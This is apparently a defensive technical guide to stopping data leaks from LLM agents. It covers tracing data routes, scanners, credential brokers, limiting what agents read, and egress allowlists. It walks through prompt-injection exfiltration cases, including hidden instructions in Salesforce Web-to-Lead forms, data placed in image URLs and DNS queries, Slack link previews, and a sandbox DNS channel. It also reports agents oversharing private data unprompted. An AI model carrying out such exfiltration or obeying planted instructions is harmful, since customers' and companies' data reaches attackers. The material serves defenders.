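The internal instructions are a harder case. Suppose they cap discounts at 15%, and a customer keeps asking for more until the assistant refuses. The customer has learned the cap, although no email quoted it. A filter that searches for the instructions' wording would miss this leak, but the label rule marks the route because the instructions feed into every email.

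### Reading the code

A small team can trace nine routes by hand. Larger applications need tools such as static analysis, which examines source code without running it. Many scanners use taint analysis, which marks certain values and follows them through the program. They usually mark untrusted input and follow it to dangerous operations, such as running a command. The same method can follow private data to a sink.

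*Agent Audit* (2026) describes a scanner for Python agents. It recognises 12 ways developers declare a tool, then follows data from the tool's inputs to operations such as database queries. It follows data only within a single function, so it can miss a path that passes through several.

Other scanners examine MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses static analysis to find a suspicious path in a server's code, then tries different prompts until an agent triggers the flaw in a running copy. In a comparison with two existing tools, it had no false positives, while the other two had rates of 24.6 to 43.1%. It missed 7.7% of the flaws, compared with 63.8 to 73.1% for the others.

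The researchers ran it on 39,884 public code repositories and found 106 previously unknown flaws of three types: injected commands, web requests to addresses an attacker chooses, and access to files outside the intended folder. They did not count tools whose purpose is a privileged operation. The sales assistant's email tool would therefore pass, because its job is to send text to an address, even though email is the sink with the highest-ranked route on the map above. A clean scan can show that tools have few coding faults, but the team still has to judge what correctly written tools can do together.

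### Asking a language model

Data can pass between two tools even when the code doesn't connect them, which is often the case. For example, a database lookup and an email function may never call each other, and data passes between them only because the model reads the lookup's result and writes the email function's arguments. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that ordinary program analysis cannot find such a link even with the complete source code.

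One example is a browser tool server that can open pages, click on them and upload files. Each function is normal for a browser, but using them in that order on an attacker's page sent a private file from the user's computer to the attacker. The maintainers first considered the report out of scope, then changed how the server handles uploads about two weeks later.

Their scanner, SCAN-MCP, uses a language model to check, for every ordered pair of tools on a server, whether the first could produce something the second uses or make the second possible. Ordinary code then discards chains that do not lead from an untrusted input to a dangerous operation. The researchers ran five scanners on the same 100 servers and tried to reproduce every reported flaw on an isolated machine.

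| Scanner | Method | Reports | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | Fixed code patterns | 141 | 27 | 19% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 191 | 70 | 37% |
| Cisco's mcp-scanner | Compares each tool's code with its description | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Language model alone | Reads the unprocessed code | 126 | 64 | 51% |
| SCAN-MCP | Language model plus code analysis and filters | 150 | 124 | 83% |

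The language model in the fourth row is also the main one SCAN-MCP uses, so the difference comes from the analysis around it. When the model was used alone, about half of its reports were wrong or impossible to confirm. SCAN-MCP also confirmed 19 flaws that involved several tools, compared with six for the model alone and none for the other three. In all 19, the last tool in the chain did not produce the effect on its own.

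These figures measure how many reports were right, not how many flaws the scanners missed. Two results from Zha and colleagues suggest that SCAN-MCP misses many flaws. With its filters off, it produced 519 reports. They confirmed 168 of these, including 44 real flaws that the filters had discarded. AI-Infra-Guard also found 43 confirmed single-tool flaws that SCAN-MCP did not. A team that has time to check the additional reports should run more than one scanner.

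SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports across 10,121 servers, while Sun and colleagues found 106 flaws in almost four times as many repositories. Much of the gap exists because Sun and colleagues counted only flaws they had triggered. Nobody has tested most of SCAN-MCP's reports, so its total is not an estimate of how many vulnerabilities exist.

*AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu et al., 2026) uses a similar method to look for private data that agents share unnecessarily. Its program first checks whether one tool's output has a type that another tool accepts, then asks a language model whether the connection makes sense. When checked against hand-drawn maps of 233 functions, the program had found 653 of the 720 real connections (91%) and added 42 false ones. Most of the connections it missed depended on unusual data formats or on links that were unclear from the tools' declared inputs and outputs.

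Shukla and colleagues also combine the two methods. A parser extracts the agents, tools and memory from the code, then a language model labels the data and lists the routes. Their pipeline uses these routes to choose patches. They do not report how many routes this step misses or wrongly adds.

### Attack graphs

An attack graph shows how an attacker could combine several weaknesses to reach a goal. Security teams have long used these graphs for computer networks. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) adapts MulVAL, a tool that generates these graphs, to applications with several agents.

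The user describes the application as a set of facts, such as which agent takes outside input, which agents exchange messages and which model each one uses. Hand-written rules then derive what an attacker could achieve. For example, one rule classifies an agent as vulnerable to prompt injection if it takes input, its model has a known weakness and it has no input filter. The output of one rule can satisfy a condition of another, and the resulting chains form the graph.

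ATAG scores a path using published success rates for each attack on each model. It multiplies the scores along the path and, where several rules lead to the same result, uses the highest. If one step worked in 60% of tests and the next in 50%, the path would score 0.3. Multiplying treats the steps as independent, but a model that obeys a planted instruction once may be more likely to do so again, in which case a long path would look safer than it is.

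ATAG's graph shows which change breaks a chain, but its rules can make a control look stronger than it is. The rules treat a missing input filter as a condition for prompt injection, so adding a filter deletes the path from the graph. EchoLeak's email, however, got past Microsoft's filter. A team using ATAG should therefore lower the scores of such paths instead of deleting them.

Gandhi and colleagues tested ATAG on a trip planner and an email responder. It reproduced the attacks they had carried out, but they had written the rules with those scenarios in mind and report no error rates. Their database of model weaknesses had 44 entries at publication. If a newer model had no entry, the graph would show no path even if the model were easy to attack.

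### Watching the agent run

Dynamic analysis runs the application and records what happens. It can confirm that a route on the map is real and show how much data travels along it. It needs inputs that make the agent use each route, and a map helps to write them. Lin and colleagues turned each route into five realistic requests, ran them with invented data and compared what the agent sent with what the task required. They define the over-exposed data as

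$$D_{OE} = \big(D_{trans} \setminus (D_{nec} \cup D_{int})\big) \cap D_{total}$$

$D_{total}$ is everything the agent retrieved, and $D_{trans}$ is the part it sent to a third party. $D_{int}$ is what the user asked to share, and $D_{nec}$ is anything else the task required, as determined by a vote of three language models. In the earlier shipping-date example, the note about late payments is over-exposed.

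The researchers tested five existing agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on the same tools. Of the 2,337 routes that the agents completed at least once, 759 (32%) over-exposed data in at least one run, even though nobody was attacking the agents. All five ran on the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the results do not describe the products as shipped. The share of runs with over-exposure ranged from 12% for Claude Code to 34% for Codex, which shows that the software around the model matters.

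Testing was much less efficient without the map. In one set of office tools, 150 requests based on the map revealed 75 of the 76 known over-exposing routes, while 300 requests written without it revealed at most a fifth of them. But AgentRaft itself found those 76 routes, so the test doesn't measure how many routes AgentRaft misses.

Logs also allow tracing after a run. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a program that traces how untrusted text in an agent's logs influenced its later actions. It compares meaning as well as wording, so it can match a paraphrase. To find influence that leaves no text behind, it replaces or removes the suspect passage and checks whether the agent would still have taken the action. It also stores labels with saved notes so it can trace a note to its origin in a later session.

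On 400 test scenarios, 92% of the connections NeuroTaint reported were real, and it found 94% of those that existed. The researchers wrote the scenarios around the kinds of influence NeuroTaint looks for, so it could do worse on other applications. It also works only on recorded runs. If the sales assistant never fetched a web page during testing, its logs would contain no trace of that route.

### What a map misses

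A map describes the application as it was when the team made it. An agent that uses MCP gets each server's list of tools when it connects, so a server's owner can add a tool without any change to the agent's code. Lin and colleagues warn that their map needs rechecking when tools change. Developers can save the list of tools they used to make the map and have the program block any tool that is new or has changed.

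Some routes run through other companies' services. SCAN-MCP examines each server separately, so it cannot find a chain that starts on one server and ends on another. In the Copilot attacks, Teams and Bing forwarded requests to the attacker, and a map that ended at Microsoft's domains would have missed that route. For each outside service, the team should check whether it stores the data it receives, passes it on or fetches any URLs it contains.

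Teams making these maps also usually assume that tools do what their code or descriptions suggest. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested two scanners on 120 deliberately malicious servers. Both performed poorly, and one, mcp-scan, detected only four. Newer scanners may do better, but a team should not rely on a scan to approve a server from an unknown developer.

A map will miss any channel that nobody thought to list. Link previews are easy to overlook because the chat app's code sends the request. To check for missing sinks, the team can compare the map with network traffic recorded during a test run and look for destinations that appear only in the traffic. This won't reveal previews fetched by a chat company's servers, because those requests never cross the team's own network. To detect them, the team can put the address of a web server it controls in a test message and watch that server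 for visits.

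## Limiting what the agent can read

Data that never enters the agent's context cannot leak from it through any channel, including ones nobody has listed, such as link previews in a chat app the company adopts next year. Keeping a source out of the context closes every route from that source through the model, while a control on one sink closes only the routes to that sink.

An agent that runs code may also reach files and settings outside its context, as Unit 42's test attacks did. Sensitive data therefore has to stay out of both the prompt and the environment where the agent's tools run.

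### Connections and access rights

The strongest measure is to leave a data source unconnected. The sales assistant answers questions about orders and prices, so it needs no access to payroll, contracts or the salespeople's inboxes. The chance that a source might help later is not a good enough reason to connect it. In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) count an item as necessary only if the agent cannot complete the task correctly without it. Information that merely adds background or lets the agent double-check does not qualify. They want the person responsible for the workflow to set the limit with a privacy reviewer or another expert, instead of leaving it to the agent.

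When the agent does need a source, the next strongest measure is to let it read only the records that the task requires and the requesting user is allowed to see.

The second condition is hard to enforce if the agent has a single account that can read everything. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, prefer per-user access through OAuth to a shared administrator's credential. With OAuth, a user signs in to a service and authorises an application to act with some of that user's rights. The application receives an access token, a credential tied to that user, so the service can apply the user's existing permissions. A junior salesperson's assistant then can't open a senior colleague's accounts, whatever requests the model generates.

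The sales assistant has another problem, because it works for a salesperson but answers strangers. The salesperson may be entitled to see hundreds of customers' records, so per-user access does not stop the assistant from telling one customer about another. The web form also doesn't verify who is writing, so anyone can type a customer's name and ask about an order. Returning only the logged-in customer's rows, as described earlier, solves both problems, but only for customers who log in. For everyone else, the tool can return public information such as list prices, and a person can handle other requests.

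### Fields, placeholders and summaries

Even the right record usually holds more than the task needs. Zhang and colleagues measured how often agents read more data than they need when nobody is attacking them. They prepared 1,182 cases in areas such as healthcare, finance and customer support, and checked that an agent could complete each one with a fixed minimum of data. In one case, the agent needs two blood-test results. It can request only those two fields, or use a wildcard that returns the whole patient record, including a national identity number and a home address.

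Ten models from 2024 and 2025 read unnecessary sensitive data in 7 to 52% of cases. This data included unrelated files, outdated records and extra fields. Models that completed more tasks generally read more of it. A privacy instruction in the prompt lowered the rate from 21 to 12% for GPT-5.1 and from 48 to 36% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. All five models given the instruction still read unnecessary sensitive data at more than half their original rate.

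Marking data as confidential did not reliably help. In cases with such a marking, five of the ten models were more likely to reveal the protected data when asked about it afterwards. The marked cases were different tasks from the unmarked ones, so this comparison can't prove that the marking caused the increase.

In the blood-test case, the agent could read too much only because the tool accepted the wildcard. A developer can remove that option and, as in the earlier shipping-date example, have each tool return only what its task needs. The developer then has more small tools to write and maintain.

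In some tasks, the agent has to refer to a person but doesn't need to know who it is. For these, the program can replace names, phone numbers and addresses with placeholders before the text enters the context, a method often called tokenisation. The model writes an email to "CUSTOMER_17", and the program fills in the real name when sending it. The agent cannot access the table that links placeholders to people.

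Replacing real values with placeholders is weaker than leaving the fields out, because the remaining text can still identify someone. An order for 400 milk churns may be enough if the region has only one large dairy. The program that restores the real values can also leak them. If it does so in every outgoing request, an injected instruction could make the agent put a placeholder in a web address, and the program would fill in the customer's phone number. It should restore values only in chosen places, such as the greeting of an email to that same customer.

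Summarising data before passing it on is the weakest of these measures, because a model decides what to keep. The pipeline from Shukla and colleagues summarises data where its analysis has found a risky flow. A language model extracts what the receiving agent needs and drops raw identifiers and credentials, while the full data stays with the parts of the application that depend on it. For messages between agents, the output is a structured record with only the fields the receiver requires. Fixed fields are safer than a free-text summary, which could include a private detail or an instruction from an outsider.

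A system can also redact sensitive content before an agent reads it. *PrivacySkills* (2026) lists several such systems, including PrivWeb, which does this in user interfaces.

### Keeping keys away from the model

A key or password leaked from a prompt is worse than most leaked data because an attacker can use it without going through the agent. Someone who obtains the sales assistant's API key can call the other service from their own computer, bypassing the assistant's field limits, recipient checks, approval steps and logs.

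A key that a user pastes into a chat can also spread to the conversation history, logs, stored memory, generated code and error messages, according to Kenney and colleagues.

Moving the key to an environment variable helps only until the agent reads the variable. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), which explains the security design of the company's automated agents, describes how an agent that follows an injected instruction and can run commands may search configuration files, logs and process information for credentials. It can then upload them or hide them in a public comment. Engineers at Anthropic describe an earlier design in which code written by Claude ran in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker only had to persuade Claude to read its own environment. An agent can also expose credentials without an attacker, as the coding assistant did when it listed every environment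 variable during a code review.

Teams may not know where all their keys are. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on healthcare agents, reports an audit that found keys in shell start-up files, project settings files, and configuration files that any user of the machine could read.

The usual solution is a credential broker, a separate component that adds the key to a request after it leaves the agent:

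1. The agent's tool sends a request with no key, or with a meaningless placeholder.
2. The broker, which runs outside the agent's sandbox, checks the destination against its list.
3. It looks up the key for that destination, adds it and forwards the request.
4. It passes the response back to the agent.

Anthropic recommends this arrangement in its Claude Code documentation. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a version for sandboxes in which the agent sees only a placeholder and a program on the host machine overwrites it. GitHub uses two components, one for the key to the language model and another for the keys to outside tools.

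Encryption complicates the third step because a broker can't add a key to a request it can't decrypt. The team can install the broker's certificate in the agent's environment so that the broker can decrypt the traffic, or write a tool that runs outside the sandbox and makes the authenticated request itself. The second option is simpler for the sales assistant because it uses its key for only one service.

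Kenney and colleagues tested a broker that their own company, Corvic AI, sells. From inside the sandbox, they looked for the key in environment variables, common file locations and the request headers visible to the agent's code. They also sent requests to three websites that return whatever they receive, to see whether the broker would attach the key for the wrong destination. All 16 checks passed, and an authenticated request to GitHub still worked. However, one connection failed because the broker put the key in a header, while the service expected it in the web address. The test was small, was run by the vendor, and did not cover redirects or a permitted service that an attacker had taken over.

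A broker hides the key, but an injected instruction can still make the agent send any request the key allows. On a 25-point scale, Kenney and colleagues put the risk from connections with excessive permissions at 20 without their broker and 15 with it. The scores are expert judgements, but the reasoning is sound. If the sales assistant's key is for a delivery service, it should permit tracking a parcel but not redirecting one.

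Short lifetimes limit the loss if a credential leaks. GitHub's documentation describes using temporary access tokens instead of stored keys for some model providers. Even a token that expires in an hour gives an attacker time to copy a customer table if the token permits it, so tokens also need a narrow scope. Anthropic's engineers caution that narrow scoping relies on an assumption about what a model can't do with a limited token, and that this assumption weakens as models improve. They preferred to make the tokens inaccessible from the sandbox.

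These designs have drawbacks. A broker gathers many keys in one place, which makes it a valuable target. Kenney and colleagues cite an incident in June 2024, when the AI platform Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to secrets it stored for hosted applications and advised affected users to replace their credentials. Keeping secrets from an agent can also interfere with its work. Coding agents need compilers, scripts and project files, so GitHub gives them a read-only view of the machine and covers selected folders with empty ones. Read-only access is not enough by itself, because the agent can still read any credentials that a code folder may contain.

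### Letting a model judge what to share

Code can separate a shipping date from a payment note when they are in different fields. But emails and documents mix the two, and developers can't always predict which facts a task will need. Some applications therefore use a model to decide what the agent can read.

Limiting what the agent can read requires a standard for what is proper to share. Many researchers use contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory that treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information, judged by the norms of the setting. A flow has a sender, a recipient, a person the information is about, a type of information and the terms under which it is shared. A customer's address may properly go to the courier who delivers the order but not to another customer. Both flows have the same label, (1, 0, 0), on the sales assistant's map because the label records the type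 of data but not the recipient.

Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*, built on this idea by splitting the work between two models:

$$U_{\min} = M(t, U), \qquad \text{answer} = A(q, t, U_{\min})$$

Here $U$ is the user's data, $t$ is the task the user set and $q$ is a question from an outside party. The first model, $M$, selects the data the task needs. The second, $A$, handles the conversation with the outsider and receives only that selection. Since $M$ never receives $q$, the outsider can't influence what $M$ selects.

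Researchers tested the design on 20 fictional people, each with 26 items of personal information, and on tasks such as booking a restaurant table. When asked ordinary questions, a single Gemini Ultra agent withheld 94% of the information it was supposed to protect. When the outsider invented a situation that seemed to justify disclosure, the agent withheld 45%. The two-model version withheld 97% under the same attack.

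The separation is still sound, although the models are old. It works only if the user's task is specific enough to show what data is necessary. "Book a table for dinner" is specific enough, but "answer this morning's enquiries" is not, because the details are in text that strangers wrote. The sales assistant's developers could define a few types of enquiry, such as order status or a new quote, with a fixed list of fields for each. A stranger could then influence which list applies but could not add to it.

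*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested whether web agents disclose irrelevant private information when no one is attacking them. The 246 tasks ran on copies of a discussion forum, a shop and a code-hosting site. Each agent received an instruction and a private conversation or document that mixed useful facts with sensitive ones. In one task, the agent had to comment publicly on a code change using a chat that also mentioned a colleague's upcoming absence. The agent included the absence in its comment.

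An agent based on GPT-4o that received both page text and annotated screenshots leaked private data in 36% of tasks. Using another model to filter out the private material first reduced leakage to 14% and task completion from 46% to 43%. Adding a privacy instruction with worked examples instead reduced leakage to 9% and completion to 41%. The filter prevented more than half of the leaks, although Zharmagambetov and colleagues call it ineffective. It might also work better than the privacy instruction under attack, because an injected instruction can contradict a prompt but can't restore text that a filter has removed.

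Leaks were most common when the agent had to write at length. At least one model leaked in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a forum post, compared with one of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list. An email assistant's work is more like writing forum posts.

Newer models complete far more tasks but still leak. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model and agent software on 936 tasks across applications such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. It counted a task as a leak if any protected item reached someone who should not have received it.

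| Model | Agent software | Tasks completed | Leaked in a single run | Leaked in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
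| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

These rates are much higher than everyday use would produce because Guo and colleagues worded the requests to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing, and kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked. The differences between agents are more informative. The same model's leak rate was about 11 percentage points higher in OpenClaw than in Claude Code, so a team can't judge an agent by its model alone.

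The agents were much better at protecting data that looks secret. On average they leaked 17% of credit-card details, but 85% of personal preferences and 77% of booking details. A late-payment note looks more like a preference or a booking detail, which is a reason to exclude it in code instead of trusting the model to recognise it as sensitive.

Guo and colleagues also checked that an agent could complete each task without the protected information. But they had placed that information next to useful facts in documents the agent needed to read. Field limits can't separate the two, and a filter like the one in AgentDAM will miss some of the protected information. If the risk of a leak outweighs the documents' usefulness, not connecting them to the agent is safer.

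### Secrets assembled from harmless pieces

All of these measures judge one item or one flow at a time, so an attacker can collect several answers that are harmless separately and combine them. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, studied this with groups of agents that each held one table. In one example, the first agent matches customer numbers to names, the second matches customer numbers to purchases, and the third holds insurance claims. Together, their answers show that a man with no diagnosed heart condition bought a blood-pressure monitor and a cholesterol test. This suggests that he is worried about his heart, which no agent's own table recorded.

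The researchers wrote 119 scenarios, with both sensitive conclusions to block and harmless ones to allow. The attacker was a Qwen3-32B model with a correct plan of what to ask, so the results approximate the worst case. The simplest agents reasoned step by step about their own data. In a defence named after theory of mind, the ability to model what others know, each agent estimated what the questioner had already learned and might infer next. In the collaborative defence, agents shared their histories of questions and answers and voted, with one vote enough to block an answer.

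Each cell below shows the share of sensitive scenarios in which the attacker failed, followed by the share of harmless scenarios that succeeded.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| Theory of mind | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
| Collaborative voting | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

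Modelling the questioner blocked most attacks but lowered the success rate on harmless requests by 2 to 13 points. Voting blocked slightly fewer attacks and avoided that drop, but about three in ten harmless requests still failed, and it got both halves of a matched pair right only 53 to 62% of the time. Voting also requires the agents to pool their past answers, which brings all the pieces together in a new place.

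A single agent can also infer private facts from records it didn't need to read, such as a pregnancy from a list of purchases. Zhang and colleagues tested cases like this and found that models, when asked afterwards, disclosed the inference 53% of the time on average. This was the highest rate among the seven kinds of excess reading the researchers studied.

Suppose a competitor asks the sales assistant on Monday and again on Tuesday how many units of a product are in stock. If the number falls from 500 to 100, somebody has probably ordered 400. Handling each enquiry in a separate context keeps customers' data apart, but it also prevents the model from detecting the pattern. A simpler defence is to make the stock tool return only "available" or "not available". That reveals less however many questions the competitor asks, though a customer who needs 300 units will have to ask a person.

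### What the GDPR requires

For personal data, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes some of this a legal duty. Article 5(1)(c) requires such data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of processing. This principle, called data minimisation, covers what an organisation processes as well as what it discloses. Loading a whole customer record to answer a shipping question is therefore hard to justify even if nothing leaks. Under Article 5(2), the organisation must also be able to show that it complies. A written list of the fields each task needs, with reasons, would help.

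Article 25 adds data protection by design and by default. An organisation must put appropriate technical and organisational measures in place both when it decides how to process personal data and while it processes the data. Which measures are appropriate depends on the state of the art, the cost, the nature of the processing and the risks to people, so the article does not prescribe a particular design. By default, the organisation may process only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. This limits how much data it collects, how extensively it processes the data, how long it stores the data and who can access it.

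The article gives pseudonymisation as an example of a suitable measure. Replacing customers' names with placeholders can count as pseudonymisation if the company separately stores and protects the table that links placeholders to names. The result is still personal data for the company, because the company can reverse the replacement. The API key and the discount rules are not personal data, so these duties don't cover them, and protecting them is a matter of ordinary security.

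### The sales assistant with less to read

The sales assistant's map began with nine source-sink pairs. Moving the key to a broker removes three. Another three involve the internal instructions, which are sensitive mainly because they contain the discount limit. The developers can move that limit into a pricing tool that takes the customer, product and quantity and returns one price. The tool returns the same price if asked again, so a customer can't find the limit by haggling. The prompt then contains only guidance on tone and format that the company would not mind publishing.

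| Source | Change | Pairs before | Pairs after |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | A broker adds it outside the context | 3 | 0 |
| Internal instructions | The pricing tool holds the discount limit | 3 | 0 |
| Customer records | Each task gets only the fields it needs | 3 | 3, with less data in each |

The context's label falls from (1, 1, 1) to (1, 0, 0). The remaining pairs connect the customer records to the three sinks. The web-request route is unnecessary, but the assistant still has to read some customer data, so the team has to close that route at the sink.

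Removing too many fields can also cause errors. Suppose the developers remove delivery addresses from the records the assistant reads for quotes. A customer in Norway asks for the total price of 40 units, including delivery. The assistant no longer has the customer's country, so it either leaves out the delivery charge or quotes the lower charge for a domestic address. Shukla and colleagues warn that their pipeline can cause the same failure if it removes a field that the next agent needs.

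Restoring the whole address would fix the quote but expose more information than necessary. Instead, the pricing tool can itself read the country from the database and return the delivery charge, so the address never enters the context. For needs too rare to justify new code, Bagdasarian and colleagues let the agent ask its user to release a withheld item. The salesperson would see which field the assistant has requested and who would receive it, then approve or refuse the request for that enquiry only.

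## Limiting where the agent can send data

The sales assistant still has three source-sink pairs, which connect the customer records to email, web fetches and the formatted reply. Egress controls, which code enforces outside the model, restrict the sinks in these pairs.

The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* reports that Zenity Labs calls technical restrictions of this kind hard boundaries, and calls training, statistical filters and system instructions soft ones. Zenity's examples of hard boundaries are that Microsoft Copilot blocks image addresses and ChatGPT checks URLs. Researchers have found ways around both, most recently in the ReLeak attacks that Simonovich describes. Developers still have to write the right rule, and most of the failures in this section come from rules with gaps.

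### Replies and link previews

Showing replies as plain text is the strictest rule for this sink, but some applications need links. Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents, uses a less strict rule. According to PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk*, code replaces every web address in a reply with a fixed marker before the reply appears on screen, unless the customer's administrator has listed the address as trusted. This covers images, links, embedded frames and style sheets, so an attacker gains nothing by switching from one notation to another.

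The redaction applies to Agentforce's chat inside the Salesforce web app. PromptArmor notes that tool calls need other defences. If the agent posts the same text to Slack, Slack's servers may fetch any link in it to build a preview.

Developers can turn off these previews themselves. Willison (2024), in *21st August 2024*, relays a tip from the security researcher Johann Rehberger that a program posting to Slack can do this with two settings in each message. If the sales assistant's developers connected it to Slack, they could hard-code both settings in the function that posts messages. The model would supply only the text, so an injected instruction could not turn previews back on.

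### How Salesforce's allowlist failed twice

ForcedLeak, an attack that the security company Noma published in September 2025, targeted almost the same set-up as the sales assistant. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attacker used Web-to-Lead, a Salesforce feature that copies enquiries from a public web form into the customer database, and hid instructions in the form's description field. When an employee later asked Agentforce to process the enquiry, it also followed the hidden instructions. It looked up sensitive details of other enquiries and put them in the address of an image.

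The employee's browser would normally have blocked an image from an attacker's server, because Salesforce's content security policy allowed images only from listed domains. But the registration of one listed domain had expired, and anyone could buy it for about five dollars. The browser then sent the data to the domain's new owner. According to Noma, as quoted by the news site Salesforce Ben, the data could not have left without this gap.

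People add a domain to an allowlist because they judge it safe at the time, but the entry stays in place if the domain later changes hands. The policy Noma examined also allowed every address under amazonaws.com, where any Amazon customer can host files, so recovering the expired domain was not enough to make the list safe.

Salesforce recovered the domain and began enforcing its Trusted URLs list, the redaction described above. It called this an extra layer of defence for cases where a prompt injection has already succeeded. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) records that by April 2026 Capsule Security had found another leak through a public form in Agentforce and a similar one in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, and that Salesforce and Microsoft issued patches.

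On 24 September 2026, Zenity Labs published SalesBleed, an attack that evaded the Trusted URLs list. It again began with a Web-to-Lead form and an employee's routine request. In Zenity's test, the agent sent out company names and deal sizes. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that the attack's instructions could have requested anything the agent's query tool could reach. *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026) adds that the agent in the test could read the tables of both customer accounts and new enquiries.

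Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, reports that the bypass worked because the check mishandled some domain endings and special sequences of characters, which let an image address through. Poireault describes it as exfiltration through the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. The two accounts emphasise different steps but are compatible. Before a browser contacts an unfamiliar site, it sends a DNS query containing the site's name, and that query can reach a server run by the domain's owner. Data placed in the name can therefore leave even if the browser never loads the image.

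According to Antipov, Agentforce could also display a notice that security policy had blocked the content even though the request had already gone out. An employee who saw the notice would have had no reason to report a leak. A second version of the attack used Slack's link previews, two years after Willison described how to turn them off.

Zenity reported the flaws on 1 June. Poireault dates the fix for the URL bypass to 18 August, and Antipov and 三村 say Zenity confirmed it on 19 August. The last of the related Slack fixes was in place by 21 September. 三村 found no public evidence that anyone had used SalesBleed in a real attack.

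A filter that scans the text of a reply has to recognise every string that a browser or chat app would treat as an address. Any string it misses leaves a gap like the one in SalesBleed. A check made when a program opens a connection avoids this problem because it uses the real destination. DNS queries need a separate rule because they happen before the connection.

An allowlist can also let data leak without being bypassed, even when the trusted company still owns the allowed domain. Willison describes a leak from the email program Superhuman, whose content security policy allowed images from docs.google.com. Google Forms runs on that domain and stores data included in a URL, so an attacker could use an injected instruction to send the contents of a user's inbox to their own form.

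Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* uses that same domain as its example of a trusted address. Administrators add it so the agent can use files in Google Drive. PromptArmor recommends two measures that would reduce the risk: avoiding wildcard entries that cover sites where outsiders can publish content, and refusing images from a trusted domain unless the application needs to display them.

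For each entry on its list of allowed domains, a team should know who owns the domain, when the registration expires, and whether outsiders can store, collect or forward data there. It should remove any entry that nobody can justify. Allowing a large public platform requires much more checking than allowing only the company's own image server, because the team has to keep up with every service the platform offers.

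### Email recipients

Allowlists for email have the same weaknesses. If a rule permits any address at a customer's company domain, its safety depends on who holds mailboxes there. Permitting gmail.com lets the agent send mail to almost anyone, because anyone can open an account.

The earlier design doesn't need a general list, because code copies the address from the selected enquiry. Code must also set every other field that can add a reader, including copy, blind copy and reply-to. If the model can fill in the blind-copy field, it can still send data to another address even when code sets the main recipient.

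When an attacker submits the enquiry, copying the address from the form still sends the reply to the person who planted the instruction. For any message that contains customer data, the tool should instead use the address on file for that customer. Customers who have changed their address then have to update it through a login page before they can get an answer about an order. Replies that contain only public information can go to the address typed into the form.

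Attachments and links to shared files need the same treatment as the message body. The sales assistant's tool can accept an order number, and its code can check that the order belongs to the recipient before attaching the matching invoice.

### Code sandboxes and domain-name lookups

The DNS problem in SalesBleed also affects sandboxes. A sandbox can block every web connection and still pass DNS queries to the outside, because programs need DNS to find the services they are allowed to use. Code in the sandbox can put data in the names it looks up, which sends that data to whoever runs the domain.

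BeyondTrust (2026) found this gap in AgentCore Code Interpreter, an Amazon service that runs code for AI agents. Amazon had described the service's Sandbox mode as completely isolated, with no external access. In the researchers' first test, a web request from inside the sandbox appeared to fail, but the DNS query for the same address reached their server. They then built a two-way channel out of DNS queries and responses, and used it to run commands in the sandbox and copy out invented customer records and keys from Amazon's S3 file storage.

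An attacker would first have to get code running in the sandbox. For an agent that analyses uploaded files, a prompt injection in a spreadsheet could be enough. The permissions the customer had given the interpreter then determined how much the attacker could take. BeyondTrust found that the default role in Amazon's starter toolkit could read all of a customer's S3 storage and every password in the customer's secrets manager.

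Amazon's response changed several times:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | BeyondTrust reports the flaw |
| 1 November 2025 | Amazon deploys a first fix |
| 17 November 2025 | Amazon says it has withdrawn the fix and is working on a better one |
| 23 December 2025 | Amazon decides to change the documentation instead |
| 16 March 2026 | BeyondTrust publishes its findings |
| 15 April 2026 | Amazon blocks the DNS channel |

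Amazon said publicly that the service was operating as expected. It said that sandbox mode allowed DNS queries so that programs could reach S3, and that customers who wanted complete isolation could use VPC mode, which runs the interpreter inside a private network that the customer configures. The need to reach S3 explains why the sandbox had to look up Amazon's own storage addresses, but not why it had to pass on queries for every other domain. The fix a month after publication suggests that passing on those other queries was unnecessary.

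Customers who relied on the original description had no warning for several months. The case supports testing isolation from outside the sandbox as well as inside, because an error message inside shows only that the connection failed. A team can run code in the sandbox that looks up a unique name under a domain the team controls, then check that domain's DNS server for the query.

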